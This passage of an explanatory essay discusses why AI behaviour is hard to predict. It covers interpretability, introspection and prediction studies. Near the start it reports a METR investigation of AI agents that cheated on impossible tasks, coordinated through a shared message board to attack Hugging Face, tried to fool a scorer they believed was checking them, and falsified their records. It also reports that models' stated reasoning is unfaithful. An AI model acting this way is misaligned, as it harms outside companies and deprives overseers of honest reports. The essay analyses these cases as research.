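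Researchers already knew that rewarding a system for passing tests could teach it to cheat, so a developer could have expected some agents to cheat when they couldn't succeed honestly. It would have been much harder to foresee that hundreds of them would divide up the work and attack an outside company. But the agents weren't hard to interpret afterwards. METR had about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. When one agent discovered the others, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Students with an impossible exam and a secret way to pass notes might also try to find out how the examiner would mark their answers.

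The agents also misjudged the people testing them. They believed the scorer would read their records to check how they had obtained their answers, so they worked hard to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

The records METR used in its reconstruction were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records examined. An AI's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints into questions, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

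The agents did not all behave alike. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong, discusses one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Someone who knew the models well might have predicted that many agents would join, but not which ones.

Nobody outside OpenAI has established which part of the agents' training made them behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks an investigation should cover, including whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether it emerged suddenly. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its next model, that it built a new test based on the incident and that Astra is its best-aligned model. The test may detect the same behaviour if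 it happens again, but not necessarily a different kind.

### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but people can sometimes learn from a stronger player's moves after seeing them. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this in a study published in 2025 with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that had learned by playing against itself. It had never seen a human game, so it couldn't have inherited its ideas from people.

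They looked for new ideas in four steps.

1. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected.
2. They kept only patterns that another network could learn from example positions, and then use to choose better moves in new positions.
3. They discarded patterns that could be explained just as well from human games.
4. They showed positions that illustrated the remaining patterns to four leading grandmasters.

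The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves by themselves. They then studied the moves AlphaZero chose in similar positions, and finally tried some new positions. All four did better than at the start. With only four players, some of the improvement could be due to practice or luck, but the study makes it plausible that people can learn ideas from a mind that is much better at chess than they are and never learned from them.

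The second step removed any ideas that were too hard to teach to another network, so we can't infer from the study how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn. The grandmasters also learned by example, so they got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without being given an explanation of how the network computed them.

### Reading a model from the inside

Mechanistic explanations of language models are still incomplete. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered various requests. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit, 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers reported that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a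 quarter of the requests they tried.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a more recent method for finding which words a model is ready to output. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. The lens measures how a pattern of activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). A pattern that generally makes the model more likely to output "France" later counts as representing France, even if the model doesn't output the word this time.

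Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such patterns the J-space. When the pattern for France is active, Claude can use it to recall France's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still spoke fluently and remembered simple facts, but it lost more complicated abilities such as deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the human brain. People can report a plan to go shopping, but not the calculations their brains make to keep them upright.

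The comparison comes from a theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that many parts of the brain can use. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed that theory, discuss the result in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey during the work, which changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model anyone can download, and says that the finding doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

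The lens could still help with interpretation, because it can reveal a concept before it appears in the model's output. But most of what a language model does happens outside the J-space. The lens also detects what the model is ready to put into words, so it might miss an idea that has no word. And, as Chalmers pointed out, a list of active concepts isn't yet a list of beliefs and goals.

### Machines that predict people

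If minds are unknowable to one another, AI can't know us either. Marcel Binz and colleagues tested this in practice with Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025. They trained a language model from Meta's Llama family on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. Centaur learned to predict each choice from the experiment's instructions and the person's earlier choices.

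It predicted the choices of people whose records it hadn't seen, and in nearly every experiment it did so more accurately than the theories psychologists had designed for that kind of task. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, replacing spaceships with magic carpets. It was predicting acts, often small ones, such as which of two slot machines someone would play next.

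Critics accept that Centaur predicts many human choices but doubt that it explains them. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people usually manage about seven, and could give reaction times of one millisecond, which no human could achieve. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose a particular option, Centaur often still gave the answers that people had given to the original task. It may therefore have learned patterns in people's recorded answers without making much use of the task instructions.

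The critics' results show that Centaur isn't a good model of the human mind in general, but someone could still use it to predict people's choices in ordinary experiments. Similarly, a dog owner's predictions of where her dog will turn are useful even if they fail in another town.

### Machines that predict themselves

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second letter of their reply to a request. They also trained other models to predict each one from records of its behaviour. On simple tasks, the models predicted themselves better than the others did, which suggests that they had some information about themselves that wasn't in the records. This failed on longer tasks, such as writing a story.

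Later tests were less encouraging. In 2025 Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked language models which sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a very similar model's. Lindsey then added the pattern of internal activity for a concept to Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, it detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

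So models know much less about themselves, each other and people than the theorems about mutual prediction allow. When a model failed to predict its own reply to a request, usually nobody was trying to outwit it.

### Why the predictions failed

Several of these failures had more than one cause, and researchers haven't separated the causes by experiment. The table gives what seems most likely.

| Failure | Most likely causes |
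|---|---|
| Lines drawn before reasoning models fell short | A new training method |
| Experts underestimated the programming score | Faster progress than they expected, and perhaps some luck |
| Forecasts of single answers got worse on new tests | Unfamiliar combinations of demands, and some chance |
| People trusted large models with the wrong questions | A pattern of abilities unlike a person's |
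| Few researchers expected emergent misalignment | Opacity, and a kind of training that nobody had studied |
| OpenAI didn't prevent the agents' attack | A new situation, with opacity about what training had taught them |
| Tracing explained only about a quarter of requests | Opacity |

Opacity means the relevant facts were in the system, but nobody could read them in time. Emergent misalignment fits this well, since researchers later found internal signs of it. A better method of looking inside the model might have warned Betley's team, but a smaller range of possible minds would not have helped, because they already had the model.

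In the other failures, new situations often mattered more. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and an unintended way to communicate. People who had only watched them work alone on possible tasks would have had little basis for predicting what they would do. This problem is also common with people. A manager may know all her employees well and still be surprised by what they do together during a strike.

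Better instruments and more experience cannot remove all uncertainty about what a language model will say, because models usually choose each word at random according to the probabilities they have calculated. Someone who knows that a model has exactly a 20 per cent chance of giving a hostile answer still cannot know which answers will be hostile, but a forecast of about 20 hostile answers in every 100 could be very accurate.

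Superior skill explains few of the failures to predict AI systems. People can't foresee AlphaZero's moves because it plays better than they do, but most of the language models in these studies surprised people by making mistakes or behaving badly. The attack on Hugging Face is a partial exception, because the agents did together what they couldn't have done alone. Skill may become a more common cause as systems improve.

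These surprises don't depend on how many minds are possible. If GPT-4o had been the only AI anyone could ever build, training it on insecure code would have had the same effect, and Betley's colleagues would have been just as surprised. The same is true of the 1,200 agents, which ran on a limited number of OpenAI's models. People misjudge what a model can do because it differs from a person, and one such model is enough to mislead them.

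The number of possible designs matters more to someone forecasting a system that doesn't exist yet. Someone who drew a line through the scores of early 2024 couldn't be sure whether the next method would speed progress up, slow it down or leave it unchanged. But developers were trying a fairly small number of methods, most based on the language models they already had, so the forecaster didn't have to consider infinitely many minds. Two years after developers changed methods, a straight line was again within two points of the best new model's score.
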